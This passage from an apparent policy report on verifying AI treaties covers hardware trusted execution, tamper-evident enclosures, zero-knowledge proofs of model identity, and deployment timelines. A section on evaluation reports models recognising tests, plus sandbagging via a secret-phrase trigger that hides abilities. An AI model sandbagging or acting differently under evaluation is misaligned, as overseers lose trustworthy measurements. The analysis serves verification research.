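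An owner could also attack the enclosure. Ansari notes that one enclosed processor is easier to protect than circuits all over a chip, but a single break-in defeats it. The processor may also slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would use 3 per cent of its computing power, and that encrypting all traffic to its memory would use 11 per cent. Ansari found no published work on how much the whole arrangement would slow a chip.

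### How a chip attests its work

The TEEs in commercial chips show which software ran, rather than how many operations it took. On an H100, attestation works roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture.
2. When the chip starts, a function called secure boot checks the firmware's signature and rejects any firmware that Nvidia has not signed.
3. The chip issues a signed report on its identity and state.
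4. A TEE on the server's main processor checks this report.
5. Keys in both processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later.

Petrie and Aarne describe the fifth step, a method from the company EQTY Lab. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. If the logs must stay secret, an approved program inside the TEE could examine them and release only a signed verdict.

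The developer can run other software outside the TEE, either on the same chip at another time or on other chips, so the verifier still needs compute accounting.

### From one chip to a rack

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's confidential computing as an early version limited to a single server. A year later, Ansari still wrote that TEEs on AI chips could not cover several chips at once, but he relied on an older source. By then, Nvidia had announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection between them and is the first product to extend confidential computing to a whole rack.

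Nvidia says the chips are in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, though not necessarily on these racks. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same speed as without encryption.

A rack still holds only a small fraction of the chips used in a frontier training run. O'Gara and colleagues put the typical number at more than 100,000, which would fill about 1,400 such racks. To verify a run of that size, an auditor would have to combine the reports from all the racks and check that no unreported machine took part.

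Physical security is a bigger obstacle. Researchers showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat leading commercial TEEs. Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A weakness in the main processor also matters, because that processor checks the AI chip's report.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that TEEs would take 1 to 4 years. TEEs that cover many chips at once, which cloud customers want, became a commercial product within about two years and without a crash programme. But a TEE that can withstand attacks by its owner needs either a redesigned chip or an enclosure around the server, so the lower end of the range is realistic only where someone other than the owner guards the machines.

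### Why enclosures take so long to test

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone broke in. Scher and Thiergart use "tamper-proof" for an enclosure that also disables the chip when this happens. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work. A guarantee about future use requires a tamper-proof enclosure, because a state that openly abandons an agreement does not care whether it leaves evidence of tampering.

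Seals and cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, can provide evidence of tampering. A tamper-proof enclosure has to react to tampering by itself. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and measures its electrical resistance. Cutting the mesh changes the resistance, which triggers a stored charge that destroys the chip. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

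Banks and other users of cryptographic devices have had such enclosures for decades, but an AI chip is harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls have to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. If each chip has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has about an even chance of losing at least one, so the operator must either open the enclosure for repairs or include spare chips from the start. False alarms also matter more if the enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the chip. One false alarm a year for every thousand chips would destroy 100 chips a year in a data centre of 100,000.

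Testing can show only that particular attackers failed with the time, tools and money they had. Each fix also creates a new design that has to be tested again. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices between them with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM one. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders have had less chance to find weaknesses.

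Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot say what it would cost per device. That cost determines whether an enclosure is good enough, because a cheater would have to open thousands of enclosures. Testers can estimate it only by becoming good at the attack themselves, which takes longer than running a pass-or-fail test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as open questions how secure existing enclosures are and whether they are compatible with high-performance chips.

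### The 2024 ranges against later evidence

Petrie and Aarne made their estimates five months after Scher and Thiergart. Both sets are ranges in years, but they do not cover exactly the same tasks.

| Instrument | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | 1–4 | No estimate |
| Tamper-evident protection | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Tamper-proof protection | 1–5 | No estimate |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1–3 | 2–4, including firmware versions |
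| FlexHEG | 2–5 | 3.7–7.9 if built into new chips |

The estimates agree most closely on tamper evidence, where much of the work is adapting existing seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the work would take 2 to 10 person-years, ideally including tests by outside attackers.

Petrie and Aarne's low and high estimates for a secure processor added to existing chips are each a year longer. Their system does more than the minimum, because it must also reconstruct a workload from the chip's operations and automatically check it against the rules. They estimate that building the main parts would take at least 42 to 92 person-years, before integration. This is well within Scher and Thiergart's limit of 200 experts for a year, but adding staff would not shorten every step, because the parts depend on each other and testers must then attack the finished system.

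The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for a built-in FlexHEG adds 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2 to 5 years therefore seems optimistic for a built-in version but remains plausible for one that inspectors can fit to existing machines.

Prototypes have not yet tested the difficult parts. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes detailed power readings from outside the chip, so it is more like the external sensors than a processor that controls the chip's data. They wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres under construction. The funded projects have since stopped, so that date is no longer realistic. If a serious effort began at the end of 2026, the 2 to 4 years they estimated would end between late 2028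 and late 2030.

Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway, to protect valuable models from theft. But when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing stopped other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. An independent team cannot complete a guarantee processor that plugs into such a server unless Nvidia changes this. A guarantee processor in the network card would depend less on Nvidia, but it would not have access to data that chips exchange over their own fast links inside a rack.

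For planning, 1 to 3 years seems reasonable for tamper-evident boxes with regular inspections, and 2 to 4 years for adding a guarantee processor with some cooperation from manufacturers. There is much less basis for estimating when a tamper-proof enclosure that can withstand attacks by a state could be ready. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 1 to 5 years may cover the time to build one, but nobody knows how many rounds of attack and redesign it would need.

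### The case against governance functions in chips

Critics object that such functions could make chips less secure. If someone breaks an encryption method built into the circuits, the owner has to replace the chip, as the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium warns in a document that Ansari cites. Intel's SGX, an older TEE, had a series of serious vulnerabilities. A faulty security block could also stop permitted work.

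Petrie proposes using several kinds of block on each chip, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. One kind would need no encryption algorithm and would instead share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. Each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 in a new licence. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year. This protection is weak by itself, but an attacker would have to defeat the other kinds too.

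Many flaws in a FlexHEG can be fixed because it can receive new firmware. In *flexHEG*, a talk about the design, Davidad says a US defence research project showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. Writing the guarantee processor's code this way would protect the code, but not the processor's circuits or enclosure.

Remote control raises a political objection because whoever issues the licences can withhold them to shut down other people's computers. Ansari expects many states to reject this as a source of geopolitical leverage. The usual reply is to require several signatures on each licence, but this works poorly between two rivals. If the United States and China each hold a key and one signature is enough, each can license its own chips for anything. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. With five states and a minimum of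 three signatures, no state could do either alone, but any three together could do both. Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum set of rules that would slow the chips but that nobody could later tighten or revoke. An owner would then know the worst that could happen. However, nobody could fix a flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation.

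A better reply is that measurement does not require remote control. A guarantee processor can sign a record of what a chip did without being able to stop the chip. Owners could even choose whether to install updates, because the signed record shows which version they used. The objection therefore applies much more to security blocks, which measure use only by rationing it, than to a FlexHEG that only reports.

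Owners also fear that a governance function could contain a backdoor for spying or sabotage. Even the random numbers that security blocks send out could hide leaked data, because they look just like encrypted data. If 10,000 blocks on each chip sent 16 bytes once a day, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a 2-terabyte model in about four months. Petrie estimates only about 10 kilobytes per chip a day, which implies fewer blocks. At that rate, the leak would take more than five years.

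To reduce this fear, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its maker could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting only on results that at least two of them agree on. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't falsify the result, but each added supplier might try to sabotage the chip.

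## Measuring the properties of a model

Suppose a treaty forbids deploying any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a developer reports a score of 12 per cent. The other side will want to know whether the developer's servers run the model that was tested, and whether a model that scores 12 per cent is unable to help build a weapon. Cryptography and secure hardware can show which model was tested, but they can't show whether the test measures the danger, which is a scientific question.

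In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated 1 to 4 years for proving that the tested model is the deployed one, 1 to 3 years for signed audit trails, and 1 to 4 years for running evaluations inside a TEE. They gave a similar range, 1 to 5 years, for better evaluation science, but nobody has defined when it would be good enough.

### Tying a result to a deployed model

Hashes allow an inspector to compare two models without seeing either, since even one changed weight gives a completely different hash. An attested evaluation uses them as follows:

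1. Both sides inspect and approve the test program, including the software that runs the model and the scoring rules, and record its hash.
2. The developer loads the model into a TEE, which hashes the weights and code, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the hashes and the score.
3. When the developer deploys the model, a TEE on each server hashes the weights and code that it loads.
4. An inspector sends the server a new random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes, as in a location check.
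5. The inspector compares the hashes. If they match, the server has loaded the model that took the test.

The verifier can also connect the model to its declared training by rerunning the last part of that training bit for bit and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the model's hash.

Scher and Thiergart considered the method mostly solved in principle and very close to production. Their estimates still run as high as four years because the signatures are useless if the owner can extract the chip's key. If existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair, they expect even these simple guarantees to take several years.

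Matching hashes also verify only the servers the inspector asks about, so the verifier still needs compute accounting. Any update to the model, even a harmless one, makes the hashes differ. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between external testing and release, citing OpenAI's o1 as an example.

A signed audit trail links the tested model to the deployed one through such changes. Each entry contains hashes of the model before the change, the code and data that changed it, the model afterwards, and the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. An inspector can follow the entries and rerun individual changes to check them.

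Scher and Thiergart suggest using the trail to limit how much a model may change after testing. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), which they cite, describes removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. An agreement would therefore have to specify which kinds of change require a new test.

The range for audit trails is probably shorter because programmers already track changes to ordinary software in a similar way. But if the trail relies on TEEs for its signatures, its upper limit should be four years, the same as for TEEs.

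Without secure chips, inspectors can repeat the test through the interface that customers use. This is quick to arrange but shows only that the two models perform similarly. If a model answers 60 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, its score on another 1,000 equally hard questions could easily differ by 4 percentage points by chance. A developer could therefore substitute a slightly different model without the inspectors noticing.

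### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof can connect an answer to a particular model even if the prover built every chip in the data centre. In outline, it works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that it cannot later match to other weights.
2. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and records the intermediate results. Each result has to follow from earlier ones, which gives a huge number of equations.
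3. It encodes the record in polynomials that are equal only if all the equations hold.
4. A hash of everything the provider has sent so far selects a random point, and the provider shows that the polynomials agree there. The provider cannot choose a convenient point.
5. Random masking numbers hide the weights.

One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. A system called Sable draws its points from about 2 × 10³⁷ possibilities, so a false equation of this degree has less than a 1 in 10³⁴ chance of passing. The full proof combines many such checks.

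In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that these proofs were infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. Anyone with the fingerprint can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

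In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. The table compares these systems with two slower ones, zkLLM, which dates from 2024, and VerInf. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured zkLLM, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays Anthropic's figure for VerInf. The measurements did not all use the same hardware.

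| System | Model and number of parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also proposes a check that requires much less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. But the provider must also reveal the weights on that path, which a developer of a secret model would not want to do repeatedly.

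FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software to process the same text. That is too much to prove every reply, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 10 per cent to the provider's chip time. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the verifier had picked.

The compute needed to prove a test hardly matters. A test of 10,000 questions, each taking up 1,024 tokens including the answer, would take one H100 about 26 hours to prove at FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second.

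### What these proofs leave open

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable has proved sequences of up to 16,384. These lengths are enough for exam questions, but many tests of dangerous abilities give a model tools and let it run for hours. FlashProve also does not cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers.

A harder problem is that the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Llama, and none matched its top choice at every token. In one set of texts, the top choices of the two versions differed at 6.8 per cent of positions. If such differences were independent, a reply of 100 tokens would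 match in full less than once in a thousand attempts.

FlashProve also has a looser setting that accepts tokens other than the top choice, but this setting gives a weaker guarantee. The cleaner solution is to deploy the whole-number version and run all the tests on it. Solberg wrote software to serve a whole-number model. It generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79 per cent of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. Two other whole-number models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A developer's models would therefore lose little ability, but the developer would have to change how it serves them.

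*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, proposes leaving the serving software unchanged and having the provider later prove a random sample of the calculations, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10 per cent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increase the proving work about 6.6-fold. The proposal also excludes some cheats designed specifically to fool the proof system, which are the kind a rival state would try.

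Sable and FlashProve also keep less secret than a TEE does. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. In both systems, the developer, as the prover, has to see the test questions. If it must commit to the weights before seeing them, it cannot train that model on the questions, but it could train its next model on them. The verifier would therefore need new questions each time, or a TEE or trusted cluster to keep the questions secret.

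The proof software can also contain errors. Anthropic has proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Help Net Security, the company doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Two states would have to examine the code themselves, though this is far easier than examining billions of transistors for a backdoor.

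Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, and for the largest, checking a 512-token piece of training takes 130.6 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 80,000 years to check every piece of a run on 10 trillion tokens, so a verifier could check only a sample. Committing to the weights takes at least another 124 seconds per billion parameters, and the weights change at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang nevertheless dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for frontier training.

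Scher and Thiergart's ranges for identifying a model still look reasonable two years after their report. A cooperative company could probably prove a model's identity within a year or two of serious effort. Between rival states, the upper end of four years is plausible for TEEs only if a chip that resists tampering by its owner arrives by then. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need such a chip and may be ready first for tests with short questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, and checking a test result doesn't require the proof to be in real time.

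### One model with several scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate rises as more of these attempts are counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

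A treaty with a limit of 40 hours would permit this model under one scoring rule and forbid it under the other two. A TEE could produce a valid signature for each of the three figures.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, but 62.7 per cent is not necessarily the better measure of what Astra can do.

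An agreement can remove some of this variation by fixing the harness, the time limit and the treatment of cheating, so that both sides would get the same result from the same model. But if the rule concerns the worst that someone could do with the model, the relevant harness is the best one anybody could build. A developer could also improve the harness after the test without changing the weights, so their hash would still match. The inspector would have to check the deployed harness as well, which is possible on the developer's servers but not if customers write their own.

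### Models that recognise tests

A test measures a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The model showed some awareness of its situation in about 13 per cent of automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, which relays a report by The Guardian. In one conversation it told the testers it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about it.

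When a model recognises some tests, the effect on its score depends on which ones. Suppose a model would comply with 10 per cent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but with none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 13 per cent of the tests at random, the testers will measure 8.7 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure only 1 per cent.

The 13 per cent figure includes only the cases in which the model revealed its suspicion. Anthropic wondered whether earlier models had recognised tests and played along. It concluded that the test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic, though it still considered the model generally very safe.

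Language models can also hide an ability by deliberately giving wrong answers on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging (van der Weij et al., *AI Sandbagging*, 2024, cited by Scher and Thiergart). A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, for example by making it fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A same-model proof would not reveal the deception, because the weights would be identical in the test and in deployment.

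Testers can try to bring out a hidden ability by training a copy of the model on examples of the task. They can also examine the model's internal workings. Both methods need much more access to the model than asking it questions does, which conflicts with security. Agreeing in advance what a TEE may run and release is simple for a fixed list of questions, but hard for an investigation in which each experiment depends on the last. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors work in a trusted cluster, or jointly building an AI system that runs the experiments and reports only the verdict. Both sides would have to trust that system.

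### Why the range for better tests is not a schedule

An engineer can specify in advance that a finished same-model proof must accept matching models, reject different ones and withstand a particular attack. Evaluation science has no equivalent specification. Researchers first have to decide which dangers matter and which abilities would contribute to them, and then find tests that measure those abilities. Some dangers arise only when a model interacts with people and other systems, which makes them hard to test before deployment.

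Progress is also hard to recognise. Someone can usually demonstrate that a cryptographic protocol has failed, but testers may find out that a capability test underestimated a model only when a user discovers a better prompt months later. A test that worked for one generation of models may fail for the next, because the new models recognise it or find ways to cheat. As with proofs of training, extra staff cannot guarantee a discovery. Scher and Thiergart contrast the narrow technical problems of secure evaluation with the "complex and long-term scientific endeavor" of making evaluation effective. Their estimate of 1 to 5 years is best read as the time in which a large effort might produce noticeably better tests.

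Proof of full elicitation is a stronger demand. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or extra training. A successful attempt proves that the model has an ability. If an attempt fails, testers know only that one method did not work, and to prove that the ability is absent they would have to rule out every other method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

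Random sampling works for training records because the list of segments is complete. Nobody has a complete list of ways to use a model, so testers cannot use 300 failed prompts to calculate the chance that they missed an ability.

Scher and Thiergart want a proof that holds even if the developer or the model deliberately underperforms, but they warn that this "may be impossible" for sufficiently advanced models. Such a model could be better at recognising tests than people are at disguising them. Training it on examples may not help either, because testers cannot write correct answers to problems that no human can solve.

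### The case for certifying less

The two sides can still certify narrower facts. The DiFR experiments already detect weights stored at lower precision. A TEE or a zero-knowledge proof could show that a server uses an approved model, or that a particular model got a particular score with an agreed harness. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. These facts don't concern hidden abilities, so certifying them doesn't have to wait for better evaluation science.

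High scores are also more informative than low ones, as long as the model did not cheat. If a model solves a dangerous task under supervision, that shows it can do so, even without a theory of elicitation. A rule could therefore require stronger safeguards as soon as a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. This works well for developers who look hard for such abilities, but it gives developers who want to avoid the safeguards a reason to look less hard.

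Negotiators could begin with technical rules that they can verify and leave open whether those rules achieve their purpose. Baker and colleagues also separate these two questions. The danger is that governments will treat a certificate for a narrow fact as a certificate of safety. For example, a same-model proof can show that everyone is using the same model, but not that the model was tested well.

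States can partly check low scores by observing what a rival's models do in practice. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful systems to have visible effects on an economy or an army. But they think two of the most important uses, AI development and cyber operations, are hard to detect from outside.

The parties could also set the permitted score well below the level that worries them. The margin would have to cover the uncertainty in the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, so if the dangerous level were 270 hours, the limit would have to be about 11 hours.

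## From a working prototype to most of the world's chips

Once an instrument has passed its tests, it still has to get onto the chips. Chipmakers can build it into new chips, which gradually come to make up most of the chips in use. Alternatively, technicians can retrofit it to machines already in use, which means making and installing millions of devices.

### Waiting for new chips

Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, every new chip carries the instrument from some day on, and no old chips are retired. After *t* years, the total has grown by a factor of *g*^*t*, while the old chips still provide the same computing power. The share of computing power not covered by the instrument is therefore *g*^(−*t*). Coverage reaches 90 per cent when the total has grown tenfold, which takes log 10 / log *g* years.

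| Growth per year | 50% covered | 90% covered | 99% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.5 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.3 | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The growth of AI computing capacity has been slowing. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest figure at 2.6-fold, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That figure covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

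A growth factor of 2.5 a year seems reasonable for planning. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Spending supports this for now. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology companies invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier.

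Supply could still slow growth. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest limit on supply in late 2025. If yearly sales stayed at their latest level, 90 per cent coverage would take almost 15 years, unless owners scrapped their old chips sooner. A treaty that restricted chip production would also slow coverage, so it would have to rely more on retrofits.

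### When only some new chips carry the instrument

Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide a rough test of the formula. They began shipping in the last quarter of 2024 and made up half of the world's peak AI computing power by mid-2026. If every chip sold in those 21 months had been a Blackwell, the formula would put their share at about 80 per cent. But Nvidia chips supplied only about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, and two-thirds of 80 per cent is about 53 per cent, close to the actual half.

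An instrument therefore needs support from all the large chipmakers. If the participating chipmakers supply a share *s* of new computing power, coverage after *t* years is *s*(1 − *g*^(−*t*)), which never exceeds *s*. Huawei made roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. If 6 per cent of new computing power stayed outside the scheme, reaching 90 per cent coverage would take 3.4 years instead of 2.5. The uncovered chips would also be concentrated in one country, and a treaty partner would care more about that than about average coverage.

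Ansari warns that the period when a few manufacturers control the supply is ending, and that developing the instruments could take about as long as that period lasts.

Even a participating company would not switch all its products at once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia first sold H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and last sold A100s, the previous design, five quarters later. A company that kept selling an old design for that long would add to the stock of uncovered chips during the rollout.

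### The old chips do not disappear

At 90 per cent coverage, all the old chips may still be running, and a small fraction of them could be enough for a violation. By the same estimates, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100 and H200 chips by the end of 2024. If a state secretly ran 100,000 of them, less than 3 per cent, at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would reach a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. In about five months they could match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run.

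The number of chips without the instrument also grows while engineers develop it. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 4 times its December 2026 level after 18 months of development and 39 times that level after four years. If development takes four years, then even when 90 per cent of computing power has the instrument, the remaining 10 per cent would equal 39 times the December 2026 total.

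Normal replacement solves only part of this problem. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers then move to newer chips because they do more work per dollar and per watt. But a state that wants unmonitored computing power has a reason to keep the old chips or buy them second-hand. Inspectors could therefore remove a chip from the list only after confirming that its owner had destroyed it.

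### How many machines a retrofit must reach

Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million AI chips dates from the end of 2025. The number at the end of 2026 is probably nearer 32 million. If total computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year and performance per chip keeps rising about 1.6-fold, the number of chips also grows about 1.6-fold.

In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. They assume the number of chips doubles every nine months, but nine months is the doubling time of the computing power added each quarter. If the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year instead, it would reach about 82 million.

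Technicians could start with the newest machines. At the growth rates assumed here, chips sold in the past two years make up about 61 per cent of all chips but provide 84 per cent of the computing power. The table shows the work needed to reach those chips, on these assumptions:

- Each server holds eight chips and needs one device.
- A team of two fits eight servers a day, including shutdown, testing and restart.
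- Each team works 250 days a year, so 1,000 teams fit 2 million servers a year.

| Installation starts | All chips | Servers to fit | Time with 1,000 teams | Teams needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 32 million | 2.4 million | 1.2 years | 1,200 |
| End of 2028 | 82 million | 6.2 million | 3.1 years | 3,100 |
| End of 2030 | 210 million | 16 million | 8 years | 8,000 |

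These figures exclude servers sold after installation starts. In 2027 alone, the world would add about 19 million chips, or 2.4 million servers. That is more servers than 1,000 teams could equip with the device in that year. Server makers would therefore have to install it before delivery, and the teams would install it on older machines.

### Production, access and downtime

If factories make two devices for every new server, one can go into the new server and the other into an old one. Clearing the backlog in the table then takes about a year, whatever the starting date, because about as many servers will be sold in the year after that date as in the two years before it. A programme starting at the end of 2028 would need about 12 million devices in its first year.

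For comparison, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65 per cent on the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a rate of 3.2 million a year. A small secure processor is much easier to make than an AI chip, could come from older production lines and would not need scarce high-bandwidth memory. But twelve million a year is still a large order, especially if each device also needs a custom enclosure. Making 3.2 million devices a year would not even keep up with new servers. Using one device for each 72-chip rack would reduce the number needed ninefold, but each device would have to monitor far more traffic.

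Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the total. A few thousand technicians could therefore reach a large share of it in relatively few buildings.

The remaining machines will take longer to find, and some owners will not let anyone in. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is nearly three times what the secret training run above would need.

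Owners will also object to downtime, since demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). The direct cost is modest. An H100 bought for $25,000 and written off over five years costs about $14 a day. At that rate, switching off the 19.5 million newest chips of 2026 for a day each would cost about $270 million, roughly 0.1% of what the five companies invested in a single quarter. Newer chips cost more, and lost revenue could be several times the direct cost.

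Installation is harder to schedule during training, when one missing server can hold up the rest. Technicians could install the device between training runs, or replace servers with spares that already have it. A permanent slowdown would waste more computing time than the installation. If the device made chips 3 per cent slower, it would waste the equivalent of 11 days every year.

### From years to dates

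The dates below assume that serious work starts in December 2026. For new chips, they use the development time of 18 months to 4 years and the four-year deployment figure that Ansari takes from CNAS. For the retrofit, they use Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2 to 4 years to develop an added secure processor, plus one year to install it. Scher and Thiergart are slightly more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG. They think engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years before fitting it to existing chips.

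| Route | Ready to install | Rollout | Widespread coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, growth of 2.5 | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | 2.5 years | End of 2030 to mid-2033 |
| New chips, CNAS rollout | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | 4 years | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 |
| New chips, growth of 1.5 | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | 5.7 years | Early 2034 to late 2036 |
| Retrofit, plus devices in all new servers | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | 1 year | End of 2029 to end of 2031 |

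For the two rows with a stated growth rate, "widespread" means 90 per cent of computing power. For the CNAS row, if every new chip carried the instrument, coverage after four years would be 97 per cent if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, or 90 per cent if it grew about 1.8-fold a year. The retrofit would reach about 94 per cent, because new servers would further reduce the left-out machines' share of computing power.

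For new chips, the CNAS rollout seems the safer basis for planning. Coverage in 2.5 years requires every large maker to switch all its designs on the same day, which is unlikely given the sales history of the A100 and H100. The retrofit dates are earlier but depend on a workforce and a supply of devices that nobody has yet organised. If work starts a year late, all the dates move back by about a year, and the number of machines to retrofit grows by more than half.

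### Steps that can overlap

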